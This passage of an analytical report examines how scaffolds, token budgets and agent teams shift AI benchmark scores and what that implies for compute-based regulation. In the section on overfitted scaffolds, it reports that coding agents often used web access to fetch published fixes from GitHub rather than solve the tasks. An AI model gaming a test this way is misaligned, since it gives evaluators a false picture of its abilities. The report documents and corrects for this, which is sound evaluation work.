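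OpenAI tested its own model in its own scaffold, on 25 games that anyone can play in advance, and gave one result for both changes together. ARC Prize's later test of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence because it used games that are not fully public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter scaffold preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

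| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

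In the Provider Adapter, Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. Its runs were cheaper at every level of effort and about 3.7 times faster. On the games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to none, so Astra should have produced little or no private reasoning for the scaffold to preserve, yet it still scored 96.7 per cent. Most of the gain at that setting probably came from the fuller history and the summaries, though ARC Prize did not test the features separately. Astra also did far better, at a lower cost, with no extra reasoning and a good history than with maximum reasoning and a poor one, so in these games more running compute did not make up for what the scaffold left out.

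ARC Prize will continue to publish both results. The Standard scaffold compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter tests a model with the features its maker designed for it. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to a regulator judging a deployed system. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard scaffold, which lacks features that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex.

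### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Results from one set of games may not hold for other tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine tests of programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, making 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. For most tests, they used a scaffold that earlier researchers had written for that test. On some, they also used a generalist scaffold, which has the same tools and prompts for every test.

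The specialised scaffold was more accurate than the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must reproduce the computed results of a research paper, and in 11 of 12 on a small set of software repairs. But the generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of those 24 comparisons, so some of the specialised scaffolds' advantage may have come from using more computation.

The better scaffold also depended on the model. On a web-browsing test, Claude models scored higher in a scaffold called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models scored higher in one called SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 on this test and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, with accuracy within two points of each other. Both the model and the scaffold differ in this comparison, so the ninefold difference in cost does not isolate the effect of the scaffold.

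Gundlach and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's public data when it covered 18 models. The strongest cases are the hundredfold cost differences mentioned earlier, which come from replacing the generalist scaffold with a specialised one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms typically cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold difference equals roughly two years of algorithmic progress.

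They also asked whether the scaffold or the model accounts for more of the variation in scores, using a regression, a statistical method that fits an equation to the data:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = test effect + b × ln(cost) + model effect or scaffold effect

Here p is the share of tasks solved. The left side of the equation stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 94 to 95 per cent counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 50 to 51. The analysis starts with only the test and the cost, which together explain about 52 per cent of the variation. Adding a separate effect for each model explains more, but replacing the model effects with scaffold effects explains more still. Adding both sets of effects, in either order, gives similar results.

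This result is about accuracy at a given price, and it does not show that the choice of scaffold matters more than the choice of model. Better models usually cost more per token, so the cost term already accounts for part of the difference between models. The equation can also fit scaffolds more closely than models, because most scaffolds appear on only one test, while a single model effect has to cover every test the model took. A model that is good at programming and bad at browsing gets a poor fit on both.

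The results also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains over the generalist scaffold, and note that the other scaffolds would have shown far larger gains over one without tools. Claude Opus carried out the analysis under their guidance.

The effect on model rankings matters more for compute thresholds than the regression does. On GAIA, a test of questions that require web search and reasoning, a pair of models had only a 58 per cent chance of keeping the same order when the scaffold changed, little better than chance. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the order largely held. The GAIA result counts somewhat against Heim and Koessler's expectation that enhancements will not cause leapfrogging. It does not directly refute it, because their claim concerns models whose training compute differs by orders of magnitude, and most of the models on the leaderboard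 were frontier models of their day.

### Scaffolds that fit one test too well

Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted, meaning that they suit the peculiarities of one test and would do worse on other work. This can happen without dishonesty, because a designer tries many changes on the same tasks and keeps the ones that raise the score. Some of those changes are real improvements, but others suit only that test or raised the score by chance.

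A scaffold can contain the answers to the test. One scaffold for TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service test, included worked examples, some of which were test questions. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after the runs, when they used a language model to search the logs, and they dropped the scaffold from their analysis. Tools can also give an agent the answers. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested coding agents on repairs to public software projects. In 71 per cent of early attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent used its web access to fetch the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and repeated the work without internet access.

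Overfitting makes a scaffold look more useful than it is, so estimates of how much scaffolds raise general ability are probably too high. This is less reassuring about misuse, because someone who wants to attack one company's network can use a scaffold that is overfitted to that network and works nowhere else.

### Comparisons that found little gain

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Readers had wondered whether METR's scaffolds held the models back, so METR compared its scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models.

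METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. ReAct and Triframe are METR's scaffolds. ReAct, the simpler one, is a basic loop in which the model takes one action and then gets the result. In Triframe, one model instance advises on strategy before each step, several others propose actions, and a further group rates the proposals. To allow for chance, METR recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of the results. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

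METR also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens to check whether it needed more computation, but the time horizon barely changed. The comparison still has weaknesses. METR tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version tuned for Codex, and describes its adaptations of the two products as rough. Codex and Claude Code are mainly for work in which a person checks in, but METR's tasks have no such person. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help to a user who was not there. METR found no clear advantage for these two strong products in autonomous work, but its results don't rule out a moderate one.

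Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested scaffolds that neither model's developer had written. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks in the open-source scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. These are the results:

| Scaffold | Qwen: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tasks solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
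|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points across scaffolds. Even that gap could be due to chance, because there were only 50 tasks and its 95 per cent interval runs from no difference to 18 points. Tokens used per solved task differed about fortyfold between Goose and OpenCode.

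The fortyfold figure is probably too high. Goose's total for Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. A scaffold that sends the instructions and the growing history on every turn can hardly use so few, so Goose's reported total probably leaves out most of the repeated input. Vats and Golev mention that the scaffolds count tokens differently but consider the ratio robust. OpenHands and OpenCode report tokens in the same way, and their counts differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

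The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop without a solution, OpenHands sometimes submitted wrong solutions, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. On tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, OpenHands solved 69 per cent and the others 38 per cent each, but each scaffold made only 16 attempts.

### How much a rerun changes

A model's answers vary between attempts, so two equally good scaffolds would get different scores. Liu and Han measured this variation by also rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal Mini-SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted most of the rest.

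At the median, a simple rerun changed the result of 13 per cent of the hard tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the scaffold also changed 13 per cent, and changing the model changed 26 per cent. On the larger set, Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across the four models, although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and Mini-SWE-Agent sends about 800. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, its maker's own scaffold, compared with 37 in Mini-SWE-Agent and 38 in OpenCode.

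This weakens the idea that developers gain a large advantage by training a model and its scaffold together, which Gundlach and colleagues suggested as a possible reason for Claude Code's exceptional results on CORE-Bench Hard. Developers can still tie a model to a scaffold, though Anthropic does not seem to have done so with Opus 5.5 on software repairs. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another.

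A few combinations of model and scaffold did differ by more than chance would explain. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. This was probably because, when a single response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led Mini-SWE-Agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, though the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

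Liu and Han calculate that a single comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. Many published comparisons of scaffolds are too small to show the gains they report or to rule out modest ones. This is a reason not to read METR's result, or Vats and Golev's, as proof that scaffolds are equal.

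### Searching for a better scaffold automatically

People wrote most of the scaffolds compared so far. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model improve one. They began with a scaffold whose only tool was a command shell and ran it with GPT-5.4 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. One instance of GPT-5.4 then read the records and reported why attempts had failed. Another edited the scaffold's files and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The next round of tests checked those predictions, and the system reversed edits that had not helped. The editing instance could not change the model, its reasoning budget or the grader.

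After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the pass rate had risen from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for Codex. To find the source of the gain, Lin and colleagues tested each of the four changed parts alone in the starting scaffold.

| Part added to the starting scaffold | Pass rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | – |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
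| Middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The memory was a list of 12 lessons from earlier runs. The improved tool was a shell that showed the model relevant hints from files near each command. The middleware, code that runs at set points in the loop, made the model check its work before finishing. The system prompt, the general instructions given before the task, contained 79 lines of advice on how to work.

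The three parts that helped added a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the complete scaffold added only 7.3, so the overall gain cannot be divided among the parts. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller combined gain to overlap, since memory, middleware and the prompt all encouraged the same final checks, and repeating them used up turns. On the 30 hardest tasks, the score was 63.3 per cent with memory alone and 53.3 per cent with the complete scaffold.

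Eighty-nine tasks are too few by Liu and Han's standard to rank parts that differ by 2 or 3 points, even with repeated attempts. The evidence that memory and tools matter more than the prompt is suggestive at best. Barbaste and colleagues cite it to support the emphasis they found in the source code of commercial scaffolds, but their study did not measure performance.

The 7.3-point gain is also probably inflated, because Lin and colleagues reported the best of the ten versions, chosen by its score on the same 89 tasks that the system had used to write them. When they moved the finished scaffold to SWE-bench Verified without further changes, it solved 75.6 per cent of the 500 tasks, two more than the starting scaffold's 75.2 per cent, and used 12 per cent fewer tokens. The gains carried over better to three models from other companies, which improved by between 5.1 and 10.1 points, but those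 tests used the original 89 tasks. Lin and colleagues read the transfer results as a sign of general engineering experience. The evidence fits that reading for other models on Terminal-Bench 2, but hardly at all for other kinds of work.

The system was better at predicting what an edit would fix than what it would break. It correctly predicted about half the tasks that began to pass, five times the rate of random guessing, but only 11 per cent of those that began to fail, twice the random rate.

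### What a poor scaffold leaves out

A better scaffold can raise scores by a lot or a little, depending mostly on what the poorer one lacks. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold discarded information that a player needed, and Astra scored 37 points higher with a different scaffold that kept it. Liu and Han cite a case in which one coding scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. They also cite an experiment in which better management of the history nearly doubled the score of a small model whose input was limited to 20,000 tokens. Scaffolds that already supplied the essentials usually differed by a few points.

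One comparison in Lin and colleagues' study fits this less well. Although OpenCode is widely used, it scored 47.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, more than 20 points below the starting scaffold, which had a single tool. The cause could be a poor connection between OpenCode and the test, or a real mismatch between OpenCode and the model.

A missing feature matters only if the task requires it. Mini-SWE-Agent has no compaction, and with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of input space on 11 of the 45 hardest software tasks. But the other two scaffolds, which have compaction, also failed most of those tasks. A programming agent can usually reread the code, so the files preserve much of its progress, whereas an agent playing ARC-AGI-3 has only the history to show what it has learned about the game. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 solved almost exactly as many hard tasks when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing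 tools or, in a separate test, its shell, presumably because the remaining tools could do the same work.

The small differences are mildly reassuring for compute thresholds. If a regulator has tested a model in one competent scaffold, moving it to another existing product for the same kind of work will probably not add much to what it can do. However, most of this evidence comes from programming, and none of the comparisons measured a dangerous ability. Some of the strongest models also score close to the maximum on the tests, so even a much better scaffold could add only a few points.

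The large differences are harder to guard against, because testers may not know beforehand that a scaffold lacks something important. ARC Prize carefully designed its Standard scaffold to make comparisons fair, and a low score in it looked like a limit of the model. OpenAI found the cause because it had built GPT-5.6 Sol, knew how the model normally ran and had a reason to doubt the result. An outside tester who gets a low score from an unfamiliar model may have none of these advantages.

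## What scaffolds and groups of agents cost in running compute

Testers can also underestimate a model by stopping it too soon. An agent that needs 30 million tokens to break into a network scores zero on a test that ends at 10 million. Davidson and colleagues found that many scaffold gains take almost no training compute. The compute needed at run time depends on how many tokens a system must use before those gains appear.

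### Scores as a curve over the token budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how agents' scores change as they get more tokens in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five tests in one simple scaffold. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, covering everything the model read and wrote, including its private reasoning. The scaffold compacted the history when it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could keep submitting new answers until it ran out of tokens or began repeating itself, and in half the runs the scaffold gave it feedback on whether each answer was right.

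The researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, so one long run also gives the score at every smaller budget. METR cautions that running the agent separately at each budget can give different results, because an agent that knows it has few tokens may work differently. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, when the token budget rises from the largest that testers usually allow to the one in the study.

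| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

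The mathematics test had only 12 problems, so the gain is between one and two of them. Testers already allow large budgets for software work, so the small gains on the two software tests do not mean that it needs little compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those tests by about 25 per cent.

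AISI, like Ord, thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the scaffold gave feedback on whether an answer was right and 8.3 when it did not. A user who doesn't know the answer can't supply that feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier AISI results from cybersecurity tests. On a set of 71 short challenges, the scores of all ten models were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI reports that agents solved about 8 per cent of its cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

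AISI also expressed these results as a time horizon, using an 80 per cent success rate instead of METR's 50 per cent. For the best current models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Each task tests a single narrow skill, so a 14-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do everything an attacker could do in 14 hours.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

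For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task would take billions. The relationship varies a lot from task to task, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

AISI describes the trend as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Its examples fit best if the exponent applies to tokens:

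human time ∝ tokens^0.7

On this reading, a task that takes a person ten times longer needs about 27 times as many tokens. With a budget twenty times larger, an agent should be able to complete tasks about eight times longer, which is close to the sevenfold rise in the time horizon.

The clearest example of a dangerous task is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues' survey of earlier tests lists budgets of 10 to 100 million tokens for this exercise, with a cost cap of about $80.

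### From tokens to operations

To compare these budgets with training thresholds, suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP.

| Tokens | Example | Running compute (FLOP) | Runs needed to equal 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | AISI's smaller cyber budget | 1 × 10^18 | 10 million |
| 30 million | Smallest budget that completed The Last Ones | 1.2 × 10^19 | About 830,000 |
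| 50 million | AISI's larger cyber budget | 2 × 10^19 | 500,000 |
| 1 billion | Rebuilding a software program from scratch | 4 × 10^20 | 25,000 |

The last row comes from MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens in this test on work that would take a human engineer weeks. Even that run uses only 1/25,000 of the compute set as the EU's training threshold.

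These figures could be too high or too low. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, and one with 2 trillion active parameters would use ten times as much compute. The two-operation rule also leaves out the work of relating each new token to a very long history, and any work on the computers that run the agent's tools. METR argues that a full account of spending should include the cost of running any experiments, which could exceed the cost of the model.

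Caching has the opposite effect, which may be larger. The history counts against the token budget every time the scaffold sends it. A 30-million-token run with an average input of 75,000 tokens has about 400 steps. If each step adds 1,500 new tokens, only 600,000 of the 30 million are new, and perfect caching would cut the computation about fiftyfold, to 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP.

Without caching, one 30-million-token run uses as much compute as an Nvidia A100 processor can deliver in about 11 hours at full output. Ten thousand such runs would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, only about 1 per cent of the EU threshold. But finishing them all within 11 hours would take at least 10,000 processors, about as many as in a large training cluster, and a cloud company would notice. About 150 processors could do the same work in a month.

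Running thousands of copies can also make a rare success likely. If one run in a thousand succeeds, 10,000 independent runs would almost certainly include a success. Real runs are probably not fully independent, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

### How agents divide the work

Orchestration lets several instances work at once and together handle more input than a single instance can accept. The main arrangements differ in how the instances share information and combine their results.

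Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one arrangement, the lead agent and helpers behind Claude's Research feature. The lead agent plans the search and saves its plan, because the scaffold cuts off its history after 200,000 tokens. It then starts several helpers, typically three to five, each with its own instructions and history. They search in parallel and return condensed findings, and the lead agent decides whether to start more helpers. When the lead agent has enough information, another agent adds the citations.

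The lead agent saves input space by not reading everything its helpers read, but it may miss something they wrongly left out. It must also give clear instructions. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent told helpers only to research the semiconductor shortage. One researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 helpers for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules on how much effort to spend on each kind of question.

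Agents can instead share a message board, such as a file that all of them can read and add to. One agent might post a weakness it found in a program, and another might use it to continue the attack. No agent needs to assign the work, and an agent that starts late can catch up by reading the board.

Most of the compute a message board uses goes to reading the posts. If ten agents each post 500 tokens and all of them read every post, together they read 50,000 tokens. If 100 agents do the same, they read 5 million. A scaffold can reduce this by showing each agent only the relevant posts, but it might hide the one that matters. Debate is a more structured form of sharing, in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

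Voting needs no communication, because the instances answer the same question separately. Suppose five instances choose between two answers, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 32 per cent of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

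When a program can check the answers, one correct attempt is enough. If five instances are each right 40 per cent of the time, at least one of them is right 92 per cent of the time. METR quotes research by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic check, the gains from majority voting and scoring models levelled off after several hundred attempts. METR also cites AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems on its first attempt, over 15 per cent with 1,000 retries and over 30 per cent with a million.

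### When more agents help or hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Google, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and the scaffold joined their outputs without comparing them. The second had a lead agent, the third used debate, and the fourth combined a lead agent with some direct exchange between helpers. The researchers tried these designs with nine models on six tests, using the same tools and prompts, and gave each team about the same total budget as the single agent. The table shows how the worst and best teams on each test changed the success rate relative to the single agent's.

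| Test | Single agent's success rate | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% (lead agent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% (debate) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% (debate) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% (separate agents) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% (lead agent and exchange) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% (lead agent and exchange) |

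Averaged over all tests and teams, the change was −0.3 per cent. Teams did well on financial analysis because agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations separately before the lead agent combined the results. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A team with a lead agent split the recipe lookup, inventory check and crafting among different agents, although only the crafting needed to be done separately.

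Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there is less left to gain. The pattern is plausible, but the 45 per cent figure is uncertain because it is the ratio of two estimates from a statistical model, one of which was not distinguishable from zero. Debate also improved results on the office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time. On the two programming tests, each combination of model and team had only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

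Teams also took more turns. A single agent averaged 7.2, a team with a lead agent 27.7, and the most elaborate team 44.3. It is unclear how much extra compute this represents, because Kim and colleagues write that they matched reasoning tokens across designs but elsewhere describe the teams as using 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that few studies have examined team size, coordination overhead and performance together.

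The larger limitation is the budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, while AISI allowed millions. With so few tokens, every message between agents leaves fewer for the task. The experiment tested teams that divided a small fixed budget, but a developer may want a team because it can use a much larger budget.

For that second use, Anthropic reports that its research system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test. One task was to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500 share index. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

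Anthropic found that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they let the system use enough tokens. It gives no score for a single agent with the same number of tokens, so the 90.2 per cent gain that teams showed on Anthropic's own test could owe more to the extra compute than to the division of labour. Anthropic also considers most programming less suitable for teams than research.

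McFadyen and colleagues tested splitting a fixed token budget among several independent attempts at the same task. Splitting the full budget among ten attempts raised average success from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3 to 70.1 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting helped only when the total budget exceeded about 23 million tokens, because shorter attempts ended too early. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

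### Which gains are cheap

Some improvements take little compute by any measure because they stop a model from wasting work. Keeping the model's history raised its ARC-AGI-3 score and reduced the tokens it used. Anthropic had an agent try a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks 40 per cent faster. The trial runs use compute only once, but every later user benefits. No limit on running compute would prevent improvements of this kind.

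Longer runs, repeated attempts and small teams are cheap only compared with training. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens makes a task up to twenty times more expensive, but the cost limit for The Last Ones was still only about $80. A cap of 10 million tokens per task would have stopped the models AISI tested from completing The Last Ones, but such a cap becomes less effective as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues' statistical analysis of the short cyber challenges implies that the output tokens needed to solve a task of average difficulty fell by roughly three-quarters over about a year of model releases.

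The same techniques use substantial compute when many people use them at once or when the work lasts for weeks. A service that handled a billion chats a day, at 1,000 tokens each and 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, would use 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If it answered every question with a team of agents that used 15 times as many tokens, it would use 6 × 10^24 FLOP a day and pass a total of 10^25 FLOP in under two days. A limit on running capacity would restrict that service, as well as anyone who wanted to run 25,000 projects of a billion tokens each at once.

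## Whether scaffold gains shrink as models improve

Newer models have already replaced most of those on which researchers measured the gains described so far. If training teaches a new model to do what a scaffold did for the old one, the new model will perform about equally well in any competent scaffold. Training compute would then again be a reasonable guide to what a deployed system can do. If scaffold gains hold steady or grow, a compute threshold will still not account for them.

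### How models absorb scaffolds

McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that training keeps building the scaffold's functions into models' weights, while engineers delete the parts of the scaffold that no longer help. In 2022, a model alternated between reasoning and acting only when prompted to. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had trained its o1 model to reason step by step.

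Scaffold gains shrink partly because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes for the scaffold to catch. McAteer points out that an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes only about 36 per cent of 20-step tasks. If a scaffold catches half of its mistakes, the agent finishes 60 per cent, a gain of 24 points. A stronger model that gets 99.5 per cent of steps right finishes 90 per cent without the scaffold, and the same scaffold adds only 5 points.

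Software repair fits this account. Barbaste and colleagues note that the minimal Mini-SWE-Agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of scaffolds a thousand times its size. Those scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so Liu and Han's controlled comparison, which found almost no difference between Mini-SWE-Agent and Claude Code, is firmer evidence.

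*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the advantage of larger scaffolds across models. In public results on SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands beat Mini-SWE-Agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In the paper's own tests on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs, OpenCode's lead over Mini-SWE-Agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. The second decline is about ten tasks and could be chance. With DeepSeek's models, the lead was small for the early R1, larger for the middle generations and 0.6 points for the latest, V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suspect that the weakest models could not use a complex scaffold and the strongest hardly needed one.

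*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026), published on Martin Fowler's website, shows the same contrast on a single task. Jain had coding agents repeatedly build the same web service, which had to answer product searches, check the data passing through it, call an ordering system and publish the first product it found. Half the agents also received specifications, examples and tests to run as they worked. A service counted as acceptable only if it passed 178 separate acceptance tests.

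GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model, succeeded in all ten runs with the extra material and all ten without it. The material multiplied its token use by about ten and its cost by nearly seven. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, succeeded in three runs out of ten without the material and in all ten with it. At $0.27 a run, Luna with the material cost a third less than Sol without it. Jain ran Sol inside Codex in both conditions, so he did not test it without a scaffold. Because Sol already succeeded every time, no scaffold could have improved its success rate.

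### Gains that have not shrunk

Jason Starace, an independent researcher, tested more directly whether scaffold gains shrink as models improve in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Before collecting data, Starace registered a prediction that scaffolds would matter less to more capable models. The experiment ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was the basic ReAct loop. In the second, a planner divided the task, an actor carried out the parts and a rater reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then followed it in a fresh session.

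The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. An error in Anthropic's service ended many of the Claude runs. The first two columns exclude those runs, and the last counts them as failures.

| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) | Level 2, errors counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
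| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The gap shrank steadily from Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku, to its largest, Opus, on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus solved 56 per cent in the basic loop and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's score in a given test and the best it could do, is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve.

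That modest conclusion is better supported than the 28-point figure. The basic loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the tools may explain some of the difference. Most of the errors occurred with the two structured scaffolds, and if the affected questions were harder than average, leaving them out raises those scaffolds' scores. Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off, because the cost was unpredictable. Reasoning is the best-known ability that developers have moved from the scaffold into the weights, so the experiment measured scaffold gains with part of what the models had absorbed switched off.

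The other evidence for lasting gains comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its pages for *CORE-Bench Hard* and for *CORE-Agent*, the scaffold that the leaderboard's team wrote for this test, give these scores for four Claude models released in 2025:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May) | 28.9% | 46.7% | +17.8 |
| Opus 4.1 (August) | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
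| Sonnet 4.5 (September) | 37.8% | 62.2% | +24.4 |
| Opus 4.5 (November) | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) concludes that newer Claude models gain more from Claude Code, but its comparison leaves out Opus 4.1, which did worse with Claude Code. Each score comes from one run on 45 tasks. When CORE-Agent gave Opus 4.1 a larger reasoning budget, its score fell by 9 points, which suggests how much chance affects these results. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is probably real, but the three-task rise from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 may be due to chance.

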